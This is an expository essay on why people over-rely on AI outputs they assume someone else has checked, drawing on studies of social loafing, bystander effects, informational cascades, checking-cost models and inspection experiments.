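# Over-reliance on AI outputs that people assume have already been checked

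## What people assume about AI output they did not check

Over-reliance on AI means accepting or acting on a wrong AI output, or using an output without the checking its risk calls for. Some people do this because they think the system is better than it is, and some because they are short of time. Others believe that a colleague, a reviewer, the tool's many other users, the company that sells it, or a regulator has already checked the output. That belief can be mistaken even when everyone is careful and honest.

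Suppose an analyst at a consulting firm asks a chatbot how fast demand for refrigerated storage is growing in Poland. The chatbot answers 11 percent a year, but the true figure is 4 percent. The analyst pastes the number into a memo without looking it up, because a manager signs off every document that goes to a client. The manager fixes a clumsy paragraph and forwards the memo without looking up the number either, because the firm expects analysts to source their own figures. The client sees the firm's letterhead, assumes that consultants check what they send out, and signs a ten-year lease on a second warehouse without checking the number.

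In *Workslop*, a representative survey of 962 full-time desk workers in the United States, 52.7 percent said they had sent other people some AI-generated content that looked finished but lacked substance, and 38 percent said they had received such work from colleagues. The survey asked whether the work was poor, not whether it had been checked, so it doesn't show how many senders expected a later reader to check it.

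Verification means checking an output against a source independent of it. The analyst could have done this by opening the Polish statistics office's tables. The manager's evening read doesn't count, because the manager compared the memo with nothing else. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure doesn't count either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people use such tools, separates attempted from successful verification, since a person may open a second source and still miss the error.

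Provenance is the record of where an output came from, who changed it and who checked what. In the memo, the note "growth figure from a chatbot, not looked up" would have been enough. A fuller record is harder to produce. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) describes workers at small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria who verify AI output before they share it. They found that even reasonable-looking answers did not reliably come with sources they could retrieve, which the paper calls a "traceability gap".

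Much of the research defines over-reliance more narrowly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as accepting incorrect AI advice, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, an analyst who pastes in an unchecked number that happens to be right has not over-relied. The wider definition counts that analyst too if a ten-year lease depends on the number, because the same habit will lead the analyst to accept the next wrong number.

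### Three assumptions

The manager in the example made an **assumption of prior review**, the belief that a particular person or team checked this output before it arrived. This belief is understandable. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, asked Microsoft employees about good and bad practice when co-workers use AI on work they pass to them. Of those whose answers were analysed, 63.6 percent said the sender should read and verify the work first. Where most people hold that rule, a recipient can easily infer that the sender followed it. One respondent complained about colleagues who forward a polished draft in which "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". The study recorded what people expect of each other but didn't measure how often senders check.

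An **assumption of collective validation** is the belief that an output must be sound because many people have seen, used or shared it. Suppose the client puts the 11 percent figure into its board slides, a bank copies it into a loan file, and a trade newsletter reports it. A new employee at the client finds the number in all three places and takes that as confirmation, although every copy came from one chatbot answer. Psychologists call treating other people's behaviour as evidence of what is correct "social proof". People can take the same attitude to a whole tool. In interviews for *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024), three participants said that media coverage or the views of friends and family affected how far they trusted ChatGPT. This is similar to believing that those friends had tested the tool, but weaker.

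An **assumption of a safeguard** is the belief that a filter, test, law, approval or company process protects the user from errors or harm in the output. The analyst assumed this about the manager's sign-off. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case at a technology company with more than 300,000 employees, which had added AI-written answers to its internal search for personnel questions. One employee told the researchers that people "innately trust things internally" and were trusting AI too much. The person responsible for the AI product described the company's message to users as "You can use AI, but the risk is on you." So some employees seem to have relied on the company's approval of the tool, while the company expected them to check its answers. Of 25 employees who filled in a survey, 13 said they never or rarely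 clicked the sources shown with an answer. Some people skipped the sources because the answer was enough for what they needed, so not all 13 count as cases of over-reliance. The evidence for the assumption itself is also thin, since it rests largely on one employee's impression of other employees.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that suppliers who promote a tool as reliable or already vetted encourage users to treat its output as checked, and that the same suppliers may also post a disclaimer meant to do the opposite. They also note that such tools have rarely been studied in real use, so it remains unclear how much a company's name on a chatbot makes people less cautious.

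### Three questions about an assumed check

Whichever of these beliefs a person holds, it only justifies skipping a check if the answers to three questions are yes.

Sometimes the check people assume was done never took place. In the memo example, nobody looked up the number at any stage. This is the simplest way for the assumption to be wrong, and often the easiest to discover, since the manager could have asked the analyst in one line. Some senders attach a note such as "AI-generated, please verify". A few of the Microsoft respondents resented these notes because they felt they were being handed the sender's work. Their resentment is understandable, but the recipient at least learns from the note that the check still has to be done, which a clean-looking draft doesn't show.

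Many checks are done properly but don't test the claim someone later relies on. A manager may have reviewed a memo only for style, for example. One participant in *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* gave ChatGPT's refusal to answer questions about violence or suicide as a reason to trust it, but a filter for dangerous topics doesn't make ordinary answers accurate. A company's approval of an AI search tool may likewise cover privacy and security but not whether last year's leave policy is still in the database. Ali and colleagues found that outdated and badly tagged articles were one source of poor answers.

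A model that is right 98 percent of the time is still wrong in some cases, and its average accuracy doesn't show which ones. Accuracy tests may also measure something different from what the user gets. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 1,298 participants, in which GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ served as medical assistants for the general public. Tested alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases. People using them as assistants did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than a control group using its usual resources. Those models are old now and the numbers will have changed, but a high score for a model on its own is still no evidence about the answer a hurried person gets from it.

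**Could the check have found the error?** A manager with no access to Polish storage data could read the memo ten times without learning whether the growth rate was right. Checks done with AI can have the same problem. One of the Microsoft respondents described colleagues who don't review code themselves and "just do a generic AI review", which the respondent could have run without them. An AI review can find bugs, but if the code's author has already run the same one, a second run may add little. Agreement between tools can also mislead. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of how people fact-check articles built on data, 12 of 22 participants trusted the result more when several tools agreed. This is sensible when the tools work from separate evidence, but two tools that read the same mistaken web page will also agree, and the user usually can't see whether the tools shared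 a source.

### Why AI output invites the mistake

People made all these assumptions about documents long before chatbots. AI makes them riskier, partly because good prose used to take effort. Someone who wrote a clear page that suited its purpose had at least spent time on it and had probably read it. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning one that carries information because faking it takes effort.

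*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how one such signal changed as language models spread: how well programmers on Freelancer.com tailored the short proposals they wrote to win jobs. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved the writer's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it correlated with effort, and effort correlated with finishing the job successfully. After language models spread, tailoring stopped predicting success. Among proposals that freelancers wrote with the site's own AI tool, better tailoring correlated with less effort.

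The employers seem to have noticed, since their willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply. Other readers seem slower to adjust. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI is now widely used for writing. When *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) gave readers no information about where a text came from, they failed to tell fluent hallucinations (plausible AI output that is false or has no basis in its source) from true text. The hallucinations scored 6.28 on average and the true text 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employers may have adjusted faster because they find out within weeks whether a freelancer could do the job, whereas the reader of a memo may never find out that a number was wrong.

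Copying an AI answer into a memo makes the problem worse because it removes the context. In the chat window, the analyst can see the question as typed, perhaps a sentence of hedging after the number, and a small notice that the system makes mistakes. People often don't include these when they paste the number into a memo. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 61 percent had avoided revealing their use of AI and 55 percent had passed off AI-generated material as their own. Shao (2025) argues in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that hallucinations may attract fewer challenges because they have no identifiable author. The problem in the memo is closer to the reverse, because the analyst appears to be the number's author and the manager credits the analyst with work the analyst never did.

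A chatbot also composes most of its answers fresh, for one user. Thousands of people may have read an encyclopedia article, and some may have complained about its errors, but usually nobody has read a chatbot's answer before the person who asked for it. The tool's popularity is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. Many people don't know that chatbots work this way. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research, in which 45 percent thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent thought a human in the background writes each answer. Only 28 percent chose the correct description, that the system predicts which words should come next, and regular users did no better. The survey didn't ask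 whether people thought anyone had checked the answers, but somebody who imagines a database entry will naturally suppose that a person put it there.

Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, makes a related argument that people lose some of their ability to correct mistakes together as debate moves from public venues into private, personalised chats. Bailey also thinks that AI answers gain credibility just by appearing inside search engines, email programs and document editors that people already trust. Both points are plausible, but Bailey doesn't measure either.

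### The difference from trusting the AI

People may use an unchecked answer because they trust the AI or because they assume someone has checked it, and the two are easy to confuse. One way to tell them apart is to imagine telling a manager, who is about to send a memo with a growth figure an analyst got from a chatbot, that nobody at the firm has looked the figure up. A manager who sends the memo anyway because the chatbot is usually right trusts the AI, while one who holds it back was relying on the analyst. The two need different remedies. Teaching the second manager about chatbot error rates may do little good, since they already think the figure needs checking and believe the analyst has checked it.

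People may also rely on unchecked AI output for reasons other than believing that someone checked it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behavior and trust as a state of mind, and lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons besides trust that people rely on a system. Some people also put less effort into a task because they share it with others, which psychologists call social loafing, without any definite belief about what the others did. When a wrong figure reaches a client, or a lawyer files a brief citing cases that don't exist, we know that checking failed, but not yet whether anyone believed somebody had checked. To find out, researchers have to ask the people involved or run an experiment that varies what people hear about earlier checks.

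### When relying on other people's checks is reasonable

A firm would get little done if each person redid all of the previous person's work. Whether someone should check again depends on how likely it is that an error remains, how likely their check is to find it, how much harm the error would do, and how much work the check would take.

Whether the manager should check a figure can depend on whether the analyst already did, which the memo doesn't record. Suppose the chatbot gets 2 percent of such figures wrong, a wrong one would cost the client $20,000, and the manager can spend $100 worth of time on a check that catches 90 percent of remaining errors. If the analyst has already checked the figure and catches 80 percent of errors, the chance of a remaining error is 0.4 percent. The manager's check is then worth 0.004 × 0.9 × $20,000, or $72, and skipping it is reasonable. If the analyst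 didn't check, the manager's check is worth 0.02 × 0.9 × $20,000, or $360, and the manager should do it.

The stakes matter just as much, and people seem to know this. The staff member responsible for the AI product at Ali and colleagues' company said "I will not sell my house because of an AI answer", and described talking to managers, colleagues and friends before any decision of that size. For a general question about leave, a quick AI summary may be enough, particularly if a mistake would show up early and be easy to fix.

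Choudhuri and colleagues suggest attaching a short summary to work that passes between people, stating who is accountable, what the AI contributed, who checked what, and which questions remain open. An AI tool could draft the summary from the work history for the sender to confirm and complete. A false entry would still mislead the next reader, but the manager would no longer have to guess whether the analyst had opened the statistics tables.

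## Theory: why extra checkers can add little, and how checking declines in a group

Suppose a batch of AI-written memos contains 100 errors, and one careful checker finds 80 percent of them, leaving 20. A second checker with the same detection rate finds 16 of those, leaving 4. People who feel safe because several people have checked a document are relying on something like this calculation. It holds only if the second checker is no more likely than usual to miss the errors the first one missed, and if both work as hard as they would alone.

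### Checkers who miss the same errors

In practice the same errors tend to get past everyone. Almost any reader notices a misspelled company name, but an incorrect growth rate of 11 percent looks plausible to both the analyst and the manager. The correlation between two checkers' misses measures this overlap. It is 0 when knowing what one checker missed doesn't help predict what the other missed, and 1 when both miss exactly the same errors.

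If two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.2 × 0.2, plus the correlation between their misses times 0.2 × 0.8. With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. Out of 100 errors, the first checker misses 20, and the second catches 8 of those rather than the 16 expected with independent misses. The other 12 get past both, so an error that the first checker misses has a 60 percent chance of getting past the second.

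Engineers who estimate the risk of human error already allow for this. Yang and Park describe one method in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. It adjusts the chance of a mistake at one step for the influence of the step before it, using five levels from zero to complete dependence. At complete dependence, a second checker adds nothing. The analyst and the manager were close to that level for the growth figure, since neither looked it up.

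### Checkers who relax because of each other

Now suppose the two checkers' misses are independent again, but each finds only 50 percent of the errors because each counts on the other. Then 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 errors remain, more than the 20 that one careful checker would leave. With independent misses, the pair does worse than one careful checker if each finds less than about 55 percent of the errors. That threshold rises to about 69 percent if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

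If only the second checker relaxes and catches 50 percent of the errors that remain after the first check, 10 errors are left, still half as many as with one checker. So a second check that introduces no errors of its own can do harm only by making the first checker less careful. In the memo example, the analyst was less careful in this way, pasting in the number because a manager signs off every document.

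Nuclear security planners have argued about the same problem. Political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards might make a site less secure. One cause can defeat several guards at once (a "common-mode error"), guards can leave the work to each other ("social shirking"), and people can take more risks because they feel protected ("overcompensation"). *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as guards were added, and the results supported two of the three. Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* accepts that such effects are possible, but says they prove only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. More guards may still bring a substantial benefit. That seems right for checkers too, since even with a correlation of 0.5, the second checker cut the remaining errors from 20 to 12.

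### When skipping the check looks rational

Suppose 10 percent of AI-written drafts contain an error, and a check finds and fixes 80 percent of those errors. A reader who believes that colleagues have checked 90 percent of the drafts should expect 0.10 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or 2.8 percent, to still contain an error. If colleagues have checked only 30 percent, the share is 0.10 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8), or 7.6 percent.

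Whether this difference matters depends on how long a check takes and how much time an error wastes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how to measure the time AI saves, uses an example in which a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. If the check catches every error, checking saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5 percent. A check that catches 80 percent of errors saves only 480 minutes per error on average, so the threshold rises to 27/480, or 5.6 percent. At either threshold, the reader who expects an error rate of 2.8 percent skips the check, but would do it if they knew the true rate was 7.6 percent.

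The misled reader does the sums correctly but starts from a wrong estimate. They expect a check to take 27 minutes and save about 13, when it would save about 36. Skipping the check therefore wastes about 9 minutes per draft on average. The reader may not notice, because the loss comes as an occasional ten-hour problem, often for somebody else.

In this example, the reader should check unless colleagues have checked at least 55 percent of the drafts. The quality of the colleagues' checks matters much less. When they check only 30 percent of drafts, about 92 percent of the errors that reach the reader come from unchecked drafts, and making their checks perfect would lower the error rate only from 7.6 to 7 percent. A reader deciding whether to rely on a colleague's check should therefore first find out whether it took place.

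### How long to check

Readers can also check a draft partially, for example by spending five minutes on it. Lijo's model covers this case by treating checking as a search. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each extra minute raises this chance by less than the minute before.

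Let q be the chance that the draft is wrong, κ the average minutes of checking needed to find an error that is present, R the minutes it takes to repair an error, and c the minutes lost later if an error is missed. Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than one minute on average. The average saving is the chance of finding an error in that minute multiplied by c − R. The reader should therefore stop when the chance that an undetected error remains has fallen to κ/(c − R), which Lijo writes as q†. This takes κ × ln(q/q†) minutes. In Lijo's example, with κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is 0.85 percent, and a draft less likely than that to be wrong needs no check.

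Readers who know the true error rate stop checking when the remaining risk of an error falls to 0.85 percent, whether the AI gets 5 percent of drafts wrong or 50 percent. A better AI therefore saves them time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until it is so good that they don't check at all.

Readers with a false belief about the error rate do worse. With Lijo's example figures, the reader who expects 2.8 percent of drafts to be wrong when 7.6 percent are checks each draft for 6 minutes instead of the 11 they should, and 2.3 percent of their drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85 percent. They save 5 minutes of checking per draft, but each draft takes 3.6 minutes longer overall once the time lost to the extra errors is counted.

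In general, this loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m) for someone whose estimate of the error rate is too low by a factor of m. A reader whose estimate is ten times too low seems 12 minutes faster per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall, while one whose estimate is ten times too high loses only 7 minutes. So a reader who can't find out whether anyone checked a draft usually loses less time by assuming that nobody did.

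These exact numbers depend on simplifying assumptions, such as that a draft contains at most one error that matters and that the reader never raises a false alarm. The direction of the effect holds more generally. Lijo proves that, whatever the relation between time spent and errors found, a reader who underestimates the error rate checks for no longer than one who knows it, and lets through at least as many errors.

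Lijo also calculates how much evidence would justify not checking. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below some threshold, someone has to audit a number of drafts equal to about 3 divided by that threshold and find no errors. That is 67 drafts for a threshold of 4.5 percent and 352 for 0.85 percent. A colleague's remark that the tool has been fine so far is much weaker evidence.

### A test on AI reviewers

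Lijo tested part of the theory with AI reviewers, using Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model received short briefs, each with nine figures about three companies, and Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The model could look up one line of a company's financial statement at a time. In its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures came to the 27 minutes used above.

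As the search model predicts, when the instructions stated the true error rate, the model nearly always checked everything or nothing, and it switched close to the 4.5 percent threshold. At an error rate of 2 percent, it checked nothing in about three in four reviews. At 5 percent, it checked every line in 54 percent of reviews, and at 10 percent and above, it checked every line in all of them.

Lijo then told the model that 3 percent of drafts were wrong when 30 percent were. The model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, compared with none of 40 when it had the true rate. It made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft on average, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none under the true rate. Based on the times given in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes later. The model still corrected the wrong figure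 every time it looked up a line that exposed it. A further instruction to treat claims about the track record as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model labeled the 3 percent figure unverified and then checked nothing.

Lijo states that this experiment provides no direct evidence about people. The model's instructions included the costs, and it acted on them, whereas an office worker rarely knows the error rate or the cost of an error. The experiment does show that telling a competent checker a false error rate can be enough to make it let errors through.

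In one case in the same experiment, skipping the review would have been right. When Lijo planted no errors, the 140 briefs drafted by the smaller model Claude Haiku 5.5 contained none. A reviewer unaware of this record checked every line of 20 drafts and found nothing to correct. The 140 clean briefs put the error rate below 2.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, which is under the threshold. Someone had to audit the briefs to learn this, and assuming that they had probably been checked would not have been enough.

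### Sharing the work and the blame

People can also know that nobody has checked a draft and still not check it. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, measured one reason for this, social loafing, which is the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. To separate loafing from the effect of group members getting in each other's way, the researchers had students shout alone while believing that others were shouting with them. The students shouted 82 percent as intensely with one imagined partner as they did alone, and 74 percent as intensely with five.

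The paper offers three possible explanations. People may suspect that others aren't trying, and reduce their own effort to keep things fair. They may aim for a total that is good enough, which takes less effort from each person when others help. Or they may see less connection between their own effort and their reward. If n people share the credit equally and nobody can tell who did what, each gets only 1/n of the value of their own contribution.

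Latané and colleagues thought the "good enough" explanation unlikely for shouting, because the experimenters kept asking for as much noise as possible. It seems more plausible for checking, where people often stop once a document looks fine. The shouting percentages can't be used to estimate detection rates, though, because checking depends on knowledge as well as effort. A closer comparison is an earlier experiment the paper cites, in which people who evaluated poems and editorials as part of an anonymous group reported less mental effort than people who were solely responsible.

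Under the 1/n explanation, sharing blame can lead the reader with the 27-minute check to skip it. Suppose the reader and a colleague both sign the memo and expect to share the blame for an error equally. The reader then counts a missed error as 300 minutes lost instead of 600. With a check that finds 80 percent of errors, the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile doubles from 5.6 to 11.25 percent. The true error rate is 7.6 percent, so the reader skips the check even though they know exactly how few drafts anyone has checked, and correcting a false belief would not help. Latané and colleagues suggest making each person's contribution identifiable, which for checking could mean recording who checked which figure.

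Loafing also depends on what people think of each other. FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, a textbook chapter, lists feeling that one's own effort is redundant as one cause of loafing. Simply Psychology's *Social Loafing in Psychology* describes an opposite effect, social compensation, in which people work harder on a task that matters because they expect their co-workers to do it badly. So a manager may read a careless analyst's memo closely and skim a careful analyst's. This is sensible if the manager is right about which analyst is careful and if the careful one did the check this time.

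### Diffusion of responsibility

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) studied why people who witness an emergency often fail to help. They started from a newspaper report that 38 witnesses had watched a murder in New York without calling the police. *Bystander Apathy*, a later account of this research, notes that the report was inaccurate, but their experiment doesn't depend on that report.

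Darley and Latané thought that other witnesses could discourage a person from helping in three ways. Witnesses share the responsibility to act and the blame if nobody does. A person who can't see what the others are doing can also assume that "somebody else must be doing something". This last reason is similar to assuming that someone has already checked an output. The other two would apply even if the person were certain that nobody had acted.

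In the experiment, students talked over an intercom and heard another participant have what sounded like a seizure. Of those who believed only they could hear it, 85 percent reported it before the victim's voice cut off. The share was 62 percent among those who believed one other person was listening, and 31 percent among those who believed four others were.

If each of n bystanders helps with probability P, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n. From these figures, the victim's chance of getting help is 85 percent with one bystander, 86 percent with two and 84 percent with five. Extra bystanders barely changed the victim's chances because each person was less likely to help in a larger group. But by 45 seconds, a lone bystander would have helped about half the time, and a group of five not at all.

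The samples were small, with 13 students in each of the two extreme conditions. The experiment also doesn't show which of the three reasons explains the result. Students in the larger groups said afterwards that they had been aware of the others but that this hadn't affected what they did. They may have been wrong about their own motives, but their answers mean the study is evidence that people act less in groups, and only weak evidence that they believe someone else has acted. Checking also differs from an emergency because there is no call for help to alert people to a wrong number in a memo.

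Responsibility can be unclear even after the fact. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count a person as responsible for a bad outcome if they could have prevented it whatever everyone else did. Responsibility is diffused when more than one person meets this condition, and there is a gap when nobody does. If the analyst and the manager could each have caught the wrong growth rate for certain, both are responsible and each can blame the other. Jiang and Naumov show that having people act in a fixed order can't remove diffusion that exists when they act at the same time, because each could still have prevented the outcome. If the checks find only 80 percent of errors, nobody could have guaranteed a correct memo, so nobody is responsible under this definition.

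### How a crowd can follow one or two people

It is riskier than it looks to assume that an AI output is sound because many people have accepted it, since their acceptance may reflect the judgement of only one or two of them. Two papers from 1992 show how this can happen even when everyone reasons well.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between restaurants A and B. They all know at the start that the odds are 51 to 49 that A is better. Each person also has a private hint about which is better, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person has a hint for B and can infer that the first had one for A. The two hints cancel out, so the second person relies on the initial odds and also goes to A. The third person learns nothing from this, because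 the second would have chosen A whatever their hint was. The third is therefore in the same position as the second, and so is everyone after. All 100 people eat at A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes an informational cascade, which begins when people do best by copying those ahead of them and ignoring their own information. In the basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability p, and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals. The first person follows their own signal. The second follows theirs if it agrees with the first person's choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't.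 If the first two both adopt, the third adopts even with a bad signal, and from then on nobody's choice adds any information.

Cascades start quickly and are often wrong. Even with very weak signals, the chance that none has started after ten people is less than 0.1 percent. When each signal is right 75 percent of the time, the crowd ends up in the correct cascade only 81 percent of the time. A thousand people's use of the same tool is then hardly better evidence than one person's own signal. If they had pooled their signals instead, they would almost certainly have found the right answer.

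The situation can be worse with AI output. In the model, the first person has some evidence of their own, but the client, the bank and the newsletter that repeated the 11 percent growth rate had none. The model's followers also know that later adopters add no information, so they don't become more confident as the crowd grows. Someone who treats a million users as a million checks is making an additional mistake, which the theory doesn't require.

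Bikhchandani and colleagues also show that cascades break easily because they are based on little information. A public signal weaker than one person's private signal can be enough to make people use their own information again. In their calculation for signals that are right 75 percent of the time, an average of one public release of information per thousand people raises the chance of ending in the correct cascade from 81 to 86 percent. Ten releases raise it to 98 percent. By analogy, a firm could correct a widespread mistake by checking a few AI answers at random and publishing the results.

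The order in which people decide also matters. If the best-informed person goes first, everybody copies them and nobody else's information is used. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be better for the less well-informed to decide first, though they doubt this would happen by itself. Banerjee shows that a group can also gain if the first few people decide without seeing each other's choices. In a review process, this would mean collecting junior reviewers' comments before the senior partner's and hiding earlier approvals from reviewers.

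Watching others doesn't always lead to herding. In a case Banerjee describes, each person estimates a number and can choose any value, so their choices reveal what they know and the group's estimates approach the truth. A choice between "approve" and "reject" hides most of what a reviewer knows. If the reviewer writes "checked the revenue figures, didn't look at the growth rate", the next reader can use that information and see what hasn't been checked.

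### A model of how checking declines

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who work through 100 tasks in a row with an AI tool available and can see what some of the others do. On each task, a person can solve it alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and verify its answer.

A correct answer scores 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The value of solving alone is the person's own expected score minus the effort. The value of accepting is the score the person expects from the AI, which Biswas calls trust, minus a penalty for using it. Verifying raises the expected score because the person may catch and repair errors, but it takes time and effort, which reduce its value. People usually choose the option with the highest value, and a parameter θ (theta) sets how reliably they do so. At θ = 10, the main setting,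 an option whose value is 0.1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

After each task, people update their beliefs about how often the AI is right. Those who verified the answer learn how good it was and give this a lot of weight, while those who accepted it unchecked get a weaker impression that is also too favourable. With a poor AI, average trust ended at 0.497 when people saw its errors by verifying, and at 0.534 when they didn't. People who stop checking therefore lose the information that might make them start again.

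Biswas first let people learn from their neighbours' experiences with the AI. Their levels of trust became more alike, but average over-reliance, measured as unchecked use weighted by how wrong the answers were, stayed at about 0.30. Neighbours faced the same AI and similar tasks, so their experiences had no systematic bias to shift the average. The average changed only when people copied their neighbours' opinions instead. In that case, it fell from 0.299 to 0.272 if the best-connected people started out cautious.

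Social proof had a much larger effect. Biswas adds s × π to the value of accepting an answer unchecked, where π is the share of a person's neighbours who did so on the previous task, weighted by their influence, and s is the strength of the social pull. As s rose from 0 to 0.6, the share of simulated people who verified answers fell from 0.29 to 0.002 and over-reliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52, even though the AI was no worse and the people were no less able.

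Biswas also derives a condition under which such a population could tip suddenly. Suppose people choose only between using the AI unchecked and being careful, and being careful has an advantage of c. If the share of neighbours who don't check rises by one percentage point, the share who don't check on the next task rises by at most θs/4 points. When θs is below 4, each increase is smaller than the one before, so the population settles at the same level wherever it starts. When θs is above 4, an increase can lead to a larger one, and the level at which the population settles can depend on where it started. For example, with θ = 10, s = 0.6 and c = 0.3, it could settle with either 7 or 93 percent of people not checking.

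The condition θs > 4 is necessary but not sufficient, because c must also lie in a certain range. For θ = 10 and s = 0.6, that range is only about 0.26 to 0.34. In the full simulation, where people and tasks vary, Biswas found no sudden tipping. Populations that began with low trust and with high trust ended at the same level for every value of s, even at θ = 30. Verification instead declined smoothly, and had already fallen to 0.04 at s = 0.3, where θs is only 3. An organisation could therefore lose nearly all its checking without the change becoming obvious at any point.

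Biswas then tried three remedies at s = 0.3, with a poor AI and hard tasks. In the table, regret is the value people lost compared with always making the best available choice.

| Remedy | Setting | Share verifying | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchecked use visible, s = 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Visible verification | Seeing others verify adds up to 1.0 to the value of verifying | 1.00 | 0.07 |
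| Damped social proof | Social pull cut to 60 percent of its strength | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Cheaper checking | Cost parameter cut from 0.20 to 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do works better than making checks easier, but the comparison is lopsided. The bonus of 1.0 for visible verification is more than three times the social pull it has to overcome, and equals the difference between a wrong answer and a correct one. With a weaker bonus, the recovery was only partial. In Biswas's sensitivity analysis, the effort of verifying also affected both over-reliance and regret in this setting more than any other parameter did. The model therefore gives little reason to neglect making checks easier. In Lijo's model, where nobody feels any social pull, easier checking lowers both the number of errors that get through and the total time lost.

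The simulation isn't fitted to data, and nobody has measured s in a real workplace. A value of 0.6 would mean that seeing everyone else skip the check is worth more to a person than turning a wrong answer into a partly correct one. That seems high for someone whose job depends on the answer. Biswas acknowledges that the numbers can't be used to forecast how fast checking will decline anywhere.

The social-proof term makes unchecked use more attractive because others do it, and the simulated people can see that those others didn't verify. The term therefore also doesn't represent a belief that others have checked. In an office, a colleague who pasted in an AI answer and one who verified it first may send identical memos. A model of assumed prior review would have to let readers mistake an unchecked memo for a checked one and lower their estimate of the error rate as a result. Biswas proposes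 estimating the strength of social proof from records of how often people verify AI answers and how this changes with what they see colleagues do. Researchers would also have to ask those people what they thought their colleagues had checked.

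## Experiments on checking after or alongside others

Researchers can test whether people check less when they believe someone else is checking by telling some participants about another checker and comparing what they miss with what people working alone miss. In the closest experiments, participants inspected circuit boards, searched noisy images for hidden letters, watched gauges in a flight simulator or judged news headlines, while believing that a robot, a partner or a crowd of strangers was also involved. These experiments didn't use chatbots, so the results are evidence about how people check, regardless of how good current AI models are.

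### A robot that inspected first

In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 students look for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Each image was blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student uncovered and how long this took.

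About half the students worked alone. The others saw red marks on their screens showing supposed defects in the boards. The researchers had placed these marks themselves, but the students believed that an industrial robot arm called Panda had inspected the boards and found the defects. They had watched it carry a webcam over a tray of boards, though it inspected nothing. The researchers asked them to find anything the robot had missed and to remove any wrong marks.

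In the first 240 images, the marks covered every defect. In the last 80, they left out 5 of the 24 defects, so the robot seemed to have found 94.8 percent over the whole session. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, missing 15 percent, while students who thought a robot had already looked found 3.3, missing 34 percent.

The students who worked after the robot don't seem to have slacked in any obvious way. Both groups uncovered about 90 percent of each board, sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11, and said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. The researchers suggest that students who worked after the robot kept moving the mouse but took in less of what it revealed. They cite an earlier study in which people using an automated aid opened the information that would have exposed an error, but missed the error and had no idea what they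 had opened. If the same thing happens in offices, nobody can tell whether a memo was checked from a log of who opened it and for how long.

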